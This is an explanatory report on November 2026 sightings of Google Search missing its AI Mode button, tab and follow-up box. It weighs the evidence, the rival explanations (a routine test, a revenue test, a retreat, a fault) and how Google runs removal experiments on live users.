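# Google's reported tests of removing the AI Mode button and AI summaries from Search, November 2026

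## AI Mode, AI Overviews and the controls that lead to them

AI Mode is the conversational part of Google Search, in which an AI model answers a user's question and any follow-up questions. Google offers it alongside the ordinary results page, and several controls on Google's pages lead to it. Between 30 October and 13 November 2026, a few people reported that some of these controls had disappeared. The first person posted a day after shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12.6%, so some reporters wondered whether Google was pulling back from AI. Others thought it was running one of its regular small experiments.

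Google distinguishes between the ordinary results page, the AI-written summary that often appears on it, and AI Mode. Some of the coverage conflated them, which made the reports harder to understand.

### One question, three kinds of result

Google's announcement, *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode*, illustrates AI Mode with a question about how a smart ring, a smartwatch and a tracking mat differ in the way they track sleep.

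Classic search returns a page of links and ads. The user opens a few of the linked pages and compares them. A follow-up question needs a new search.

An AI Overview is an AI-written summary that Google places on that same results page. Some news reports call it an "AI summary". Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes it as a snapshot of key information with links for further reading. Google shows one only when its systems determine that AI would be especially helpful for the query. For the sleep trackers, it might be a short comparison of the three devices, with the usual links still on the page. A results page with an AI Overview is still classic search.

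AI Mode is a separate interface that shows an AI answer in place of the results list. It uses a technique Google calls "query fan-out", which divides the question into subtopics, searches for all of them at the same time across several data sources, and combines the results into one response with links. Google says that in the sleep-tracker example, the model makes a plan, runs searches, and adjusts the plan based on the results. The user can then ask in the same conversation what happens to heart rate during deep sleep. When confidence in the quality of an answer is too low, AI Mode shows web links instead.

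### Where the entry points sit

An entry point is any control that takes a user into AI Mode. The sightings of November 2026 concern three of them.

The AI Mode button sits inside the search box on Google's homepage. Much of the reporting on the missing controls goes back to Barry Schwartz, who edits Search Engine Roundtable, a news site for search marketers. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Removing AI Mode From Search Bar*, dates the button to May 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*, reports that Google began testing a button there on 11 June 2025, so the exact date is uncertain. Schwartz also reported, in *Google Search Bar Testing AI Mode Button Inside Search Results Page* (2026), that in September 2026 Google tested the button in the search bar at the top of the results page.

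The AI Mode tab is in the row of filters above the results, with All, Images and News. Someone who has searched for sleep trackers can click it to send the same query to AI Mode. In the 2025 version, the tab was to the left of "All", according to Aleyda Solis' *5 Early Observations about The New Google AI Mode in Test*.

The "Ask anything" box is a text field under an AI Overview. According to Google's help page, mobile users select "Show more" to open the full overview, then type a follow-up into the box. The search continues in AI Mode, which keeps the context of the original question, so someone who asked about sleep trackers can ask about heart rate without mentioning the trackers again. In August 2026 Google tested a version that loaded a fuller answer and the box without a click on "Show more", as Schwartz noted in *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses* (2026).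 AI Mode has its own "Ask anything" bar near the bottom of the screen, but the November reports concern the box under the AI Overview.

That was the layout at the time of the sightings. Google changed the homepage again later in November. *Google's homepage is losing its iconic 'Google Search' button* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Google began replacing the old "Google Search" button with AI controls. *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google made the AI Mode button switch back and forth between the two interfaces.

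Each of these controls is only a way to open AI Mode. Google also lists a direct web address for it and a control on the home screen of its phone app. Removing the homepage button affects neither. Len Raleigh, who reported the missing button on 30 October, wrote that he still had AI Mode on other machines and in other sessions. Schwartz does not mention anyone trying the direct address from an affected browser, which would have been the simplest way to check whether AI Mode still worked there.

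AI Overviews are a separate feature, and hiding an entry point to AI Mode does not remove them. Screenshots in Schwartz (2026), *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again*, show that in the sighting of 13 November the AI Overview was still on the page, but without its "Ask anything" box. On 10 November, TecStudio's *Google pode testar busca sem a aba dedicada ao AI Mode* (2026) relayed a private-browsing case in which AI summaries still appeared. Rijo writes that a search bar without an AI Mode button "is not Search without AI".

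Hiding a control may still considerably affect how many people use AI Mode. After her first tests, Solis judged that visits to it depended heavily on the "Dive deeper in AI Mode" button that Google then placed under AI Overviews. She did not expect many users to click the tab. This was one consultant's impression of an early version, but if she was right, Google could considerably reduce the use of AI Mode by hiding links, without changing the service itself.

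### When Google launched AI Mode

Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024 at I/O, its annual developer conference. The sources give several dates in 2025 for AI Mode because Google released it in stages.

Google announced AI Mode on 5 March 2025 as an experiment in Labs, its program for users who sign up to try unfinished features. Google first invited subscribers to Google One AI Premium, a paid plan. Google's own post gives the details, PYMNTS's *Google Unveils Expanded AI Overviews and Experimental AI Mode* gives the exact date, and Google's monthly recap, *The latest AI news we announced in March* (2025), also lists the release.

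On 1 May Google opened AI Mode to anyone in the United States willing to join through Labs. It also said a "small percentage" of people in the country would start seeing an AI Mode tab in the following weeks, according to MacRumors' *Google Rolling Out New AI Mode Tab for Search* (2025).

On 20 May 2025, Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of Search, announced that AI Mode was rolling out in the United States with no Labs sign-up, and that a new tab for it would appear in Search over the coming weeks (Reid 2025, *AI in Search*). Her post is the best source for the date of the general US opening. Rijo dates it to 1 May, which is correct only for people who signed up through Labs. By June 2026, Google's help page listed more than 150 countries and territories where AI Mode was available.

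### What a user can switch off

Google gives users no switch for AI Overviews or AI Mode. On its help page, it classes AI Overviews as a core part of Search, like the fact boxes it calls knowledge panels, and says that such features "cannot be turned off". PPC Land (2026), the marketing news site that Rijo founded, compared ten search engines in June 2026 and found that Google had no built-in setting to disable either one. Labs once had a switch for AI Overviews, but Google removed it in May 2024 when it released the feature to the general public. Labs still has a switch named "AI in Search", which controls experimental features.

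The main workaround is the Web filter, another item in the row above the results, sometimes under "More". It reduces the page to text links, so the sleep-tracker question returns web pages and no summary. The filter covers one search at a time, but Chrome users can make it permanent. Corbett (2026), in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*, explains that they can add a custom search engine in the browser's settings, with the code "udm=14" in its address, and make it the default. Every search from the address bar then opens in the Web view. Corbett lost some conveniences this way, including top news stories, the fact boxes and the calculator in the address bar. PPC Land adds that the code has no effect inside AI Mode, and that Safari on phones does not let users edit a search engine's address.

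Corbett's other trick is to add "-ai" to the end of a query. A hyphen directly before a word makes Google filter that word out, and in practice the AI Overview disappears too. The user has to type it every time, and it is a poor choice for searches about AI. Both tricks affect the results page, so neither removes the AI Mode button from the homepage.

Two newer controls do not let users turn off AI answers in Search. In June 2026, Google gave website owners a way to keep their content out of its AI features. On 30 November, it announced a setting that lets users keep their search history while opting out of its use for AI training, in *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026).

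PPC Land's June finding still held at the start of December. Corbett found no off switch in October, nor did Tangermann on 8 November in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (2026). A dispute over American schools provides the clearest evidence. On 3 November Google announced that it would turn off Search and its Gemini products for school pupils' accounts until administrators turned them on, as Schwartz reported in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (2026). Administrators could not choose Search without AI because "Search and AI are deeply integrated," said Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, whom the Associated Press quoted in ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026). Pupils at schools that ban AI would also lose Search. The Los Angeles school district nevertheless removed AI Overviews from its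 devices in mid-November. The Associated Press thought it had probably used another company's software. On 1 December Merod described growing pushback against Google's requirement from district leaders and policymakers in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (2026).

Google's settings have no option to turn off the AI Mode button, so a user who finds it missing cannot have disabled it there. Either Google did not send the button, the page failed to load properly, or something in the browser hid the button, such as an extension that removes AI features.

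### The events of 28 October to 13 November

Two of the sightings came from incognito sessions or their equivalent in another browser. An incognito session is a private Chrome window that starts signed out of the user's Google account and without cookies from earlier visits, the small files that let a website recognize a returning browser. Google therefore has less information to identify the visitor, and a control missing from an incognito window may still appear in a regular window on the same computer. In August 2026, for example, Google showed some signed-out visitors a trial homepage without the classic search button. The usual design came back as soon as they logged in, according to TechSpot's *Google is testing a new homepage that buries the search button*.

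The main events, in order:

- 28 October: Google told investors that searches in AI Mode earned less than ordinary ones.
- 29 October: Alphabet's Class A shares dropped to $283.82, a loss of 12.6% and, according to Rijo, the worst day since their stock-market debut in 2004.
- 30 October: Len Raleigh posted on X that AI Mode had disappeared from Google in his incognito Chrome session.
- 3 November: Schwartz published Raleigh's screenshot and said that he could not reproduce it.
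- 4 November: Rijo examined the case and noted that Google had not commented in any of the reports.
- 10 November: TecStudio relayed a report by the website Search Engine Watch that the AI Mode tab had gone missing during private browsing.
- 13 November: Schwartz reported that Glenn Gabe had seen a results page with neither the AI Mode tab nor the "Ask anything" box.

Two reporters interpreted the first of these sightings differently on 3 November. In *Google spent months pushing AI mode*, Steele (2026) raised the possibility that Google might return to basic search. Schwartz supposed that Google was comparing a tiny group of users with everyone else. The sightings don't establish whether Google was beginning a retreat from AI Mode or running a routine test.

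## What users saw and who could not reproduce it

The coverage of the missing controls is based on three sightings. Len Raleigh and Glenn Gabe each posted one on X, and the website Search Engine Watch published the third. There may have been others. *Google zabrał niektórym podsumowania AI. Bada grunt po potężnym tąpnięciu na giełdzie* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, mentions several X users who replied to Raleigh that AI features sometimes vanished for them too. Its title says roughly that Google has taken AI summaries away from some people and is testing the ground after a plunge on the stock market. The claim about summaries goes further than any of the three sightings.

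| Observer | Date | Browser | Missing | Still there | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Len Raleigh | Posted 30 October | Chrome, incognito | AI Mode button on the homepage | AI Mode in his other sessions and on other machines | Screenshot of the homepage, reprinted by Schwartz |
| Search Engine Watch | Reported by 10 November | Incognito, browser not named | AI Mode button, AI Mode tab, AI Mode entry under "More" | AI Overviews and the ordinary filters | Image of the interface, described by TecStudio |
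| Glenn Gabe | Posted 13 November | Not stated | AI Mode tab, "Ask anything" box | AI Overview | Screenshots, reprinted by Schwartz |
| Unnamed X users | By 4 November | Not stated | "AI elements", at times | Not stated | None in Spider's Web |

### What each observer reported

Raleigh, whom Steele identifies as the chief executive of a company called Optimize My Firm, wrote that "Google took away AI Mode in incognito / Chrome". His screenshot supports a narrower claim, because it shows Google's homepage and so documents only the loss of the AI Mode button. None of the articles about his post mentions whether he ran a search in that window, or whether the AI Mode tab appeared if he did. He inferred that the change was "just a test" because he still had AI Mode elsewhere. Rijo noted on 4 November that nobody had reported Raleigh's country, type of device or account status. Raleigh could have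 signed in to Google inside the incognito window.

The Next Web's *Google is testing a homepage without a Search button* reports that some signed-out visitors in August 2026 saw a trial homepage that kept the AI Mode button inside the search box. That was less than three months before Raleigh's post about the missing button, so it is unlikely that Google had never given the button to signed-out visitors.

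The Search Engine Watch sighting covers more of the interface, but the details come third-hand. TecStudio credits Android Headlines, which had picked the story up from Search Engine Watch. In this account, the row of filters began with "All", followed by images, videos, news and forums. The AI Mode tab and the button in the homepage search box were both absent. AI Mode was also missing from the "More" menu, where a user would expect to find it if Google had only moved the tab to a less prominent position.

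Gabe, a search-marketing consultant, first noticed that the "Ask anything" box was missing, then that the AI Mode tab was gone too. "Are they really testing removing AI Mode," he wrote. Schwartz published Gabe's screenshots next to the normal versions, including the row of tabs in his own browser, which still showed AI Mode. His headline refers to Google dropping AI Mode from the "search bar", which a reader could easily take to mean the box on the homepage, but the article is about the row of tabs. Schwartz does not say whether Gabe still had the homepage button or was in an incognito session.

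A missing tab is fairly weak evidence on its own. SE Ranking's *Understanding Google's AI Mode*, a guide from a company that sells search-marketing software, notes that the tab does not appear for every query. It cites an X post by Brodie Clark, who used a sample of 3,049 queries. The guide quotes a Google announcement from July 2025, and Google may have changed the rule since, but Gabe could have typed a query that never produced the tab. The missing follow-up box makes this less likely, because two features would have to be missing from the same page for unrelated reasons. Google displays the homepage button before the user types anything, so the query cannot explain its absence for Raleigh or for Search Engine Watch.

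The three descriptions overlap only partly. Two observers lost the homepage button and two lost the tab. Only Gabe reported losing the "Ask anything" box, and TecStudio does not mention whether the AI Overviews in the Search Engine Watch case still had one. All three observers could have seen the same version of Search, with every entry point hidden, and described only the parts they noticed. Google could equally have been running separate tests of separate controls. Determining which happened would take screenshots from a single session showing the homepage, the row of tabs, the "More" menu and the bottom of an AI Overview.

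### What a screenshot can establish

A genuine screenshot is evidence that one browser once displayed a page without a certain control. The cause could still be a loading fault or a browser extension.

A browser extension is an unlikely explanation for what Raleigh saw, because Chrome does not run extensions in incognito windows unless the user allows it. A loading fault is harder to rule out in his case, because he provided one picture with one control missing, but it doesn't fit the other two sightings well. Search Engine Watch found AI Mode missing from three places while the rest of the navigation worked, and on Gabe's page the AI Overview loaded without its follow-up box. A fault would have had to affect only the links to AI Mode each time. It is much more likely that Google sent at least some users a version of Search without these controls.

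The three sightings could have come from a very small group of affected users or a fairly large one. Gabe and Search Engine Watch follow Google's pages professionally and are quick to spot a changed layout, but most people who lost a button would probably not notice, and few of those who did would post a screenshot.

None of the reports gives the country in which an observer was searching. Spider's Web wrote that Google was probably experimenting mainly on users in the United States, but its only evidence was that it could not see the change itself. TecStudio also left open whether the change affected only private browsing. Two of the three sightings came from incognito windows, but it is not known whether Gabe was using one too, so the reports can't settle the question.

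The dates of the sightings also don't show when the change began. X encodes the posting time in each post's number, which puts Raleigh's post at 13:18 UTC on 30 October. Google must have sent him the altered page by then, but it could have started days or weeks earlier, before the sell-off of 29 October. He would have found out only when he next opened an incognito window and looked at the search box. His post and Gabe's were two weeks apart, but a single test may not have run throughout that time.

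### The failed attempts and the replies on X

Three publications tried to see the change for themselves, one of them twice, and all of them failed.

Schwartz tried first and could not reproduce the result. His article on Raleigh's post appeared on 3 November, but he had last edited it on 1 November, so he must have tried within about two days of the post. Steele reported on 3 November that Android Authority could not reproduce it either. A day later, the reporter at Spider's Web ran what sounds like the most thorough check, using several devices, platforms and browsers, and found AI elements in Google Search every time.

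Schwartz tried a second time to reproduce the change after Gabe posted at 19:22 UTC on 13 November, a time derived from the post's ID number. He published a screenshot of his own, normal page 23 minutes later. Google could have ended the test Raleigh saw before reporters checked for it. It had little time to do that in Gabe's case, so Schwartz was more likely outside the group that received the altered page.

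None of the reporters describes their method in much detail. Schwartz and Steele do not say whether they used incognito windows, and Spider's Web does not list the browsers it tried. No one has published an attempt to reproduce the Search Engine Watch sighting. If Google was testing on a small share of users, nearly everyone who checked would have seen the normal page, so their failure to reproduce the sightings casts little doubt on them. It is evidence against a general removal, though, because everyone who checked would then have found AI Mode gone, and Raleigh would not have had it on his other machines.

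The replies on X are the closest thing to a successful reproduction. Spider's Web reported that several users read Raleigh's post, checked for themselves and noticed that AI elements sometimes disappeared from Google Search, but it did not name or quote these users or include their pictures. Schwartz and Steele both link to Raleigh's post without mentioning such replies. Rijo wrote earlier on the same day as Spider's Web that only one person had reported seeing the change. He may have missed the replies, or they may have arrived later.

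Even if Spider's Web summarized the replies accurately, "AI elements" is too vague to be of much use. It could refer to the AI Mode button, the tab or an AI Overview. Google does not show an AI Overview for every query, so a user who went looking for a change after reading Raleigh's post could easily have mistaken an ordinary page of links for part of a test. The replies suggest that Raleigh may not have been alone, but they can't be counted as further sightings without knowing what each person saw.

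The August homepage test was much better documented. Search Engine Watch also noticed that test, and The Next Web reports that it reproduced the page in Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Robby Stein, a vice president for Google Search, then confirmed on X that Google was testing the design with a small number of users, according to Android Authority's *Google is testing Search without the 'Google Search' button* (2026). Search Engine Watch had therefore been right about a similar change three months earlier, which is some reason to trust its November report despite the third-hand details. But TecStudio does not describe anyone repeating the November observation in a second browser, and Google had not commented.

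### Whether AI Overviews disappeared

Spider's Web is the source of the claim that Google removed AI summaries. The article's headline and introduction describe a version of the search engine without AI, in which any query returns only raw results.

The rest of the article does not support this. It reports that Raleigh lost AI-related functions in incognito browsing, and that some X users saw AI elements vanish. In discussing what Google might be testing, the reporter writes about how a missing AI Mode would affect revenue but doesn't mention AI Overviews, although he explained the difference between the two features at the start. The article has no screenshot of a results page without an AI Overview. Its top picture is an archive photograph, labeled for an October story about charges against Google by UOKiK, the Polish competition authority.

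Raleigh's screenshot doesn't show whether AI Overviews were affected, because it shows the homepage, where they never appear. He wrote only about AI Mode. Rijo reviewed the reports of Raleigh's case and found none that described AI Overviews as affected. Nobody has published evidence of whether they appeared on the results pages in Raleigh's incognito session.

The other two observers looked at results pages, and both saw AI Overviews. In the Search Engine Watch case, TecStudio states that the summaries remained and that users lost only the separate route to longer conversations with the AI. Gabe's case is better documented, because his screenshot shows an AI Overview without the "Ask anything" box.

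It is also unsurprising that Search Engine Watch saw AI Overviews in a private window. Signed-out users once did not get them, but *Google AI Overviews In Incognito Mode (Not Signed In)* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2024) reports Google's confirmation in August 2024 that it had begun showing them to signed-out users in the United States. An American user would therefore have seen the summaries in an ordinary incognito session in November, and if someone had found them missing, private browsing alone would not explain it.

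To support the stronger claim that Google removed AI Overviews, a user would need two screenshots of the same query taken at about the same time, one from a session with an AI Overview and one from a session without. Ideally the user would repeat this with several queries, since Google shows no summary for many searches anyway. Neither Spider's Web nor any other article about the sightings offers such a comparison. There is no direct evidence that Google removed AI Overviews, and the two relevant sightings suggest that it did not. The evidence does show that users lost some entry points to AI Mode.

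## How reporters and Google explained the missing button

Google has not said why the controls disappeared, so every published explanation is someone else's guess. Rijo made this point on 4 November about all the explanations circulating at the time. According to Rijo, the news site NewsBytes presented the change as a way to find out how often people use the button and whether they would miss it, but cited no source for this.

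None of the writers spelled out what their explanation predicts, so the last column of this table is inferred from the premises.

| Explanation | Who proposed it | Premise | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine comparison on a small group | Schwartz, 3 and 13 November | Google often hides features from a few users to compare them with the rest | Most people who check see the normal page |
| Measure of whether users miss the button | NewsBytes, 4 November | Google wants to know how much people use the shortcut | Other entry points stay, so Google can see who turns to them |
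| Test of the effect on revenue | Spider's Web, 4 November; unnamed people in Schwartz, 13 November | AI Mode brings in less from ads than classic search | Google hides as many entry points as it can from a typical sample of users, probably in the US |
| Withholding AI Mode from people Google can't track | Steele, 3 November | Ads earn too little when Google knows nothing about the user | AI Mode is missing from most incognito sessions |
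| Return to plain search | Steele, 3 November | AI Mode is unprofitable and unpopular | More and more users lose AI features, including AI Overviews |
| Loading fault or accidental change | None of these writers | Pages sometimes load badly, and Google sometimes makes mistakes | The control returns after a reload or a quick correction |

### A comparison on a small group

Schwartz thought Google was running the test "just to track data and compare it to the masses". He had seen similar changes before. Four weeks before the sell-off in Alphabet's shares, his article *Google Search Testing Dropping I'm Feeling Lucky Button* (Schwartz, 2026) reported an apparent test of removing one of the oldest buttons on the homepage. For some searchers, the button disappeared once they started typing, and others saw AI buttons added to it.

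His explanation covers how Google might have made the change but barely addresses why. A company can use a small comparison group to study many questions, such as whether people miss a button or whether AI Mode reduces revenue. The revenue theory and Schwartz's own idea of "ongoing tests" could therefore both be true, although he presented them as alternatives on 13 November.

In NewsBytes' more specific version, the test was meant to show whether people miss the homepage button. Google would hide the button and see whether people click the AI Mode tab instead or stop using AI Mode, so the tab would have to stay in place. Raleigh's screenshot is compatible with such a test because it shows only the homepage. The Search Engine Watch sighting fits poorly because the tab and the entry under "More" were missing too. Google could have been measuring whether users miss AI Mode as a whole, but that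 is a broader question than the one NewsBytes described.

A revenue test fits the later sightings better. Spider's Web reasoned that AI Mode gives people less need to scroll through the results page, where Google shows ads, and encourages them to talk to a chatbot instead. Hiding only the homepage button would make any loss of ad revenue harder to measure, because some users would still reach AI Mode through the tab, so Google would do better to hide every entry point it could. But it would do the same to measure how AI Mode affects the number of searches people make, their satisfaction or computing costs. The later sightings therefore suggest that Google was testing AI Mode as a whole, but they don't show that revenue was the reason.

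Spider's Web also presented the experiment as a reaction to the fall in the share price. The timing makes this unlikely. Raleigh posted his screenshot just under 24 hours after regular trading opened on 29 October, so Google would have had to decide on the test and launch it within a day. Google might have managed that, since it can switch the button off remotely, but it had no need to wait for the sell-off. It knew how much AI Mode earned before investors did, and could have started a revenue test at any time.

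### Whether Google would withhold AI Mode from users it can't track

Steele suggested that Google might be weighing whether to offer AI Mode to people who "can't be tracked and targeted with ads". This explanation was reasonable to consider because Raleigh was using an incognito window, but its plausibility depends on how much advertising value Google loses when a user opens one.

Google can choose a search ad from the query alone. Someone who types "smart ring for sleep tracking" may want to buy one, and a company that sells smart rings can bid to show an ad for those words without knowing who typed them. Google still receives the user's approximate location, language and device type. It can also connect searches within the same incognito session, because cookies set there last until the user closes the private windows.

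Google loses the user's earlier history unless the user signs in. An advertiser can't easily raise its bid for someone who looked at its smart rings last week, and it may be unable to connect the ad with a purchase made later in a regular window. Some ads are probably worth less as a result. But this is also true of classic search, which Google still offers in incognito sessions. Steele's explanation works only if the missing history hurts AI Mode more than it hurts classic search, and she gives no reason to expect this. It might even hurt AI Mode less, because a user who asks about smart rings, then about battery life, then about models under $200 gives Google more information than a single query would.

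A better argument for her explanation is that an AI Mode answer, which can involve many searches at once, probably costs more to produce than a page of links, so Google might prefer not to spend that money on users who bring in less. However, Search Engine Watch saw AI Overviews in its incognito session, so Google was still paying for AI answers there. A short summary may cost less than a long conversation, though.

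Google's other choices also count against the tracking explanation. According to its help page, people can still use AI Mode with search history turned off, although they can't pick up where they left off. In the August homepage test, Google gave AI more prominence for signed-out visitors, the people it knew least about. They got three extra AI shortcuts, for creating images, asking about files and brainstorming, which disappeared when they logged in. The Next Web found that two of the three worked without an account.

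An older rule suggests the opposite. Google's help page *"AI Mode" in Search Labs* tells users to sign in with incognito mode turned off. This is weak evidence about the version Google later opened to everyone, because the Labs version had to recognize the accounts that had joined.

Opening private windows on a few computers could have confirmed whether Google was withholding AI Mode from incognito users, but none of the reporters describes doing this. Raleigh wrote that he still had AI Mode "on other sessions" but did not say whether any were incognito. A change might also show up first in a private window simply because the window starts with fresh cookies, so Google may place it in a different test group from the user's regular browser.

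### A return to plain search

Steele also suggested that Google might bring back "basic search functionality", and she was open about hoping it would. Her evidence is thin. She mentioned an Easter egg, a hidden joke that Google had added the day before for the video game *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, which took users to the 1998 version of the search engine. The game came out in 1998, which is enough to explain why Google chose that version.

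She also cited an analysis by the AI company Oumi for *The New York Times*, which found that AI Overviews were wrong 10% of the time. This could be a reason for Google to remove them, but the two observers who looked at results pages in November still saw them. There is no sign of a return to plain search, which would require removing AI Overviews.

Her article also contains evidence against a retreat. She reported that Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, felt "very good" about the direction of AI Mode, and that Google was preparing to place ads in users' follow-up questions. A missing button in a few browsers is weak evidence that Google had changed course, although companies sometimes do so after optimistic statements.

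### A fault or an accidental change

Of the three sightings, only Raleigh's could plausibly have come from a page that loaded badly. He could have ruled this out by reloading the page and posting a second picture.

A mistake by Google is harder to rule out, because one wrong setting could hide several controls at once. Google has made at least one visible mistake with AI Mode. Search Engine World's *Google Tests Making AI Mode the Default Search in Chrome* describes an experimental setting that would send searches from Chrome's address bar to AI Mode. The headline called this a test, but Rajan Patel, Google's vice president of engineering for Search, replied that the feature had appeared in error and that Google did not plan to make AI Mode the default for Chrome searches.

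The missing controls were more likely a deliberate test than a mistake, though a mistake is possible. The sightings span two weeks, and Google would probably have fixed a mistake soon after people started writing about it. A mistake could explain the sightings only if it went unfixed for that long or if Google made more than one.

### How the story changed as others retold it

Schwartz wrote on 3 November that Google was "supposedly" testing the removal, but his headline, "Google Tests Removing AI Mode Button From Search Bar", presented the test as fact. About 40 minutes later, Fraga's (2026) *Google testa remover botão do AI Mode da busca*, published on the Brazilian site Google Discovery, did the same in its headline and summary. Rijo found that Search Engine Roundtable's daily recap left out the qualification that same day, and that NewsBytes reported the test as fact on 4 November. By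 13 November Schwartz was referring to "our reports of Google removing the AI Mode buttons", although the article he linked to was about one screenshot that he had failed to reproduce.

The claim also became broader. Raleigh's picture showed a homepage with one button missing. Steele's article called this "Search without AI Mode", and Spider's Web said in its headline that Google was taking away AI summaries. Other writers were more careful. TecStudio had its information third-hand, but it said in its headline only that Google "may" be testing the change and told readers that nobody had confirmed a general removal.

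Steele wrote that Alphabet lost $500 million on the stock market, and the page title in Android Authority repeated the figure, but the actual loss was close to $500 billion. Rijo puts it at $482 billion, a fall of 12.6%, which implies that Alphabet had been worth about $3.8 trillion. A loss of $500 million would have been about 0.01% of that. Spider's Web correctly reported "almost 500 billion dollars".

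Steele and Spider's Web share a more important error. Both report that Schindler blamed the loss on weak revenue from AI Mode, and both connect this with the fall in Alphabet's market value. Schindler could not have been explaining that fall, because he spoke on 28 October and the shares fell the next day. Southern (2026), in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, had already reported Google's explanation on the evening of 28 October, New York time, after the stock market closed. According to Southern, search revenue growth had slowed for a second quarter in a row, and Google gave lower monetization in AI Mode as one reason. Search revenue was still growing, so there was no loss of revenue either.

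The error makes a retreat look more likely than it was. If a Google executive had blamed AI Mode for the worst day in the history of Alphabet's shares, hiding the AI Mode button the next morning would look like damage control. Schindler actually described a drag on growth. That could still be a reason for Google to measure AI Mode's effect on revenue, but it is a much weaker reason to abandon the service.

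### PPC Land's answer to "retreat or test"

Rijo asked whether the missing button was a retreat or a test, and concluded that "nothing so far shows Google giving up on AI Mode". He thought the timing had given a single screenshot more weight than usual. Google had extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries that same week, which would be an odd step if it were about to drop the product.

He also argued that a missing button would be nothing new because Google had been moving the entry points to AI Mode for more than a year. One of his examples is a worldwide test from December 2025 that let mobile users go straight from an AI Overview into AI Mode. That test shows that Google experiments with these controls, but it is a weaker precedent for removing a button because it added an entry point. The apparent test of removing "I'm Feeling Lucky" is a closer precedent, although that button is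 unrelated to AI Mode.

Rijo's conclusion was sound given what he knew. He published it before the other two sightings became public, when the homepage button was the only control reported missing. The later reports make it more likely that Google was testing the removal of AI Mode from several parts of Search, a more serious experiment than hiding one button. They don't show that Google had decided to act on the results.

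The ad expansion also does not rule out a retreat. Google must have planned it before the sell-off, so it shows what the company intended then. Google could have continued with those plans while testing what would happen without AI Mode. A company considering a retreat would probably begin with such a test, so "retreat" and "test" are compatible explanations. Evidence of a retreat would have to come from what Google did afterward, for example if it hid the controls from many more users or stopped adding ads to AI Mode.

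### Google's silence

Google neither confirmed nor denied the test in any of the November reports. Rijo wrote on 4 November that the company had not commented in any of the coverage, and TecStudio repeated the point from Android Headlines on 10 November. Schwartz's article of 13 November has no comment from Google either. Neither he nor Steele mentions asking for one, so it is unclear whether Google declined to answer or they never asked.

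Google has answered such questions before. In May 2025 a spokesperson confirmed a test that replaced the "I'm Feeling Lucky" button with an AI Mode button for some Labs users (The Express Tribune, 2025). Robby Stein confirmed the August 2026 homepage test on X, and Patel explained the Chrome setting. In all three cases Google was giving AI more prominence, or appeared to be. The November reports suggested it might be giving AI less, and they came just after a record fall in the shares, when any comment about AI Mode might have attracted investors' attention. That could be why Google kept quiet, but it may also have seen no need to discuss a small test.

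Even a reply from Google might not have settled the question. In September 2025, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, posted that AI Mode would become the default search experience. Two days later, according to Rijo, he said he had not meant that AI Mode was replacing main Search.

The closest thing to a later statement is a post by Stein on 19 November, which Mehta quotes. Stein announced a sidebar on the desktop homepage for returning to recent AI searches and wrote that people were bringing more questions that "aren't just one and done". He did not mention the missing controls, so the post doesn't show whether Google had been testing Search without AI Mode, or why. It does show that the company was still promoting conversational search six days after Gabe's sighting.

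## What a test that removes a feature can measure

Most explanations for the missing controls assume that Google was running a removal test, in which a company hides an existing feature from a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. The methods Google has described for experimenting on Search would explain how Raleigh could lose the AI Mode button while Schwartz still saw a normal page.

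### How Google tests a change on live users

To measure what the AI Mode button contributes, Google would first need to divide visitors at random, using either their account, if they are signed in, or a cookie in their browser. A hash function, which is a formula, can turn each account number or cookie into a number from, say, 0 to 999. It spreads visitors evenly over the thousand numbers but always gives the same account or cookie the same number, so a visitor stays in one group from day to day. Google could then hide the button from everyone with the number 0, which is 0.1% of visitors, and compare them with the people who have the number 1.

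The numbers don't depend on who the visitors are, so both groups should contain the same mix of countries, phones and interests. Both groups also live through the same holidays and news events. If people without the button make fewer searches, and the gap is too large to be a coincidence, the missing button is the cause.

Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, a web page whose latest figures are for 2023, describes the rest of the procedure. Google usually starts by showing a change to 0.1% of people and comparing them with a control group. It looks at "a very long list of metrics", including what people click on, how many searches they make, how often they abandon a search and how long they take to click a result. Engineers and data scientists then decide whether to launch the change. In 2023 Google ran 16,871 of these live experiments, about 46 a day, and launched 4,781 changes.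 It reported more than 17,000 live experiments for 2019, and at that rate some people will often see an unusual page.

One visitor can be in many experiments at once. *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Tang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built for this. Engineers sort the parts of a page into layers, and a visitor can be in only one experiment per layer. Two experiments on the same button would share a layer, so no visitor would be in both, while an experiment on the color of ads could include visitors from either. A list of about 1,200 Google experiments, described in Search Engine Land's *Inside Google's secret search systems*, includes names such as "ShoppingOverlappingDomain", so Google appears to have kept the basic idea since 2010.

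Knowing that experiments can overlap also helps in judging whether the sightings came from one test or several. If one experiment hid the AI Mode tab from a random 1% of visitors and an unrelated one hid the "Ask anything" box from an independently chosen random 1%, only one visitor in 10,000 would lose both. Gabe lost both, and Search Engine Watch lost three controls at once. Each was much more likely to be in a single experiment that hid several controls than in several separate experiments at once.

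### Why a company hides a feature it means to keep

Google's page describes giving a new feature to a few people. Once everybody has the feature, Google can get a comparison group only by taking it away from some users.

Comparing people who use AI Mode with people who don't would be much easier than removing the feature, but the two groups probably differ in other ways, such as how long their questions are or how much they like new technology. Comparisons between pages have the same problem. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (2026) found that users clicked a search result on 8% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15% of their visits to pages without one. The paper notes that it could not determine whether the summaries caused the difference. Google decides which searches get an AI Overview, and it may choose searches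 where people would click less anyway.

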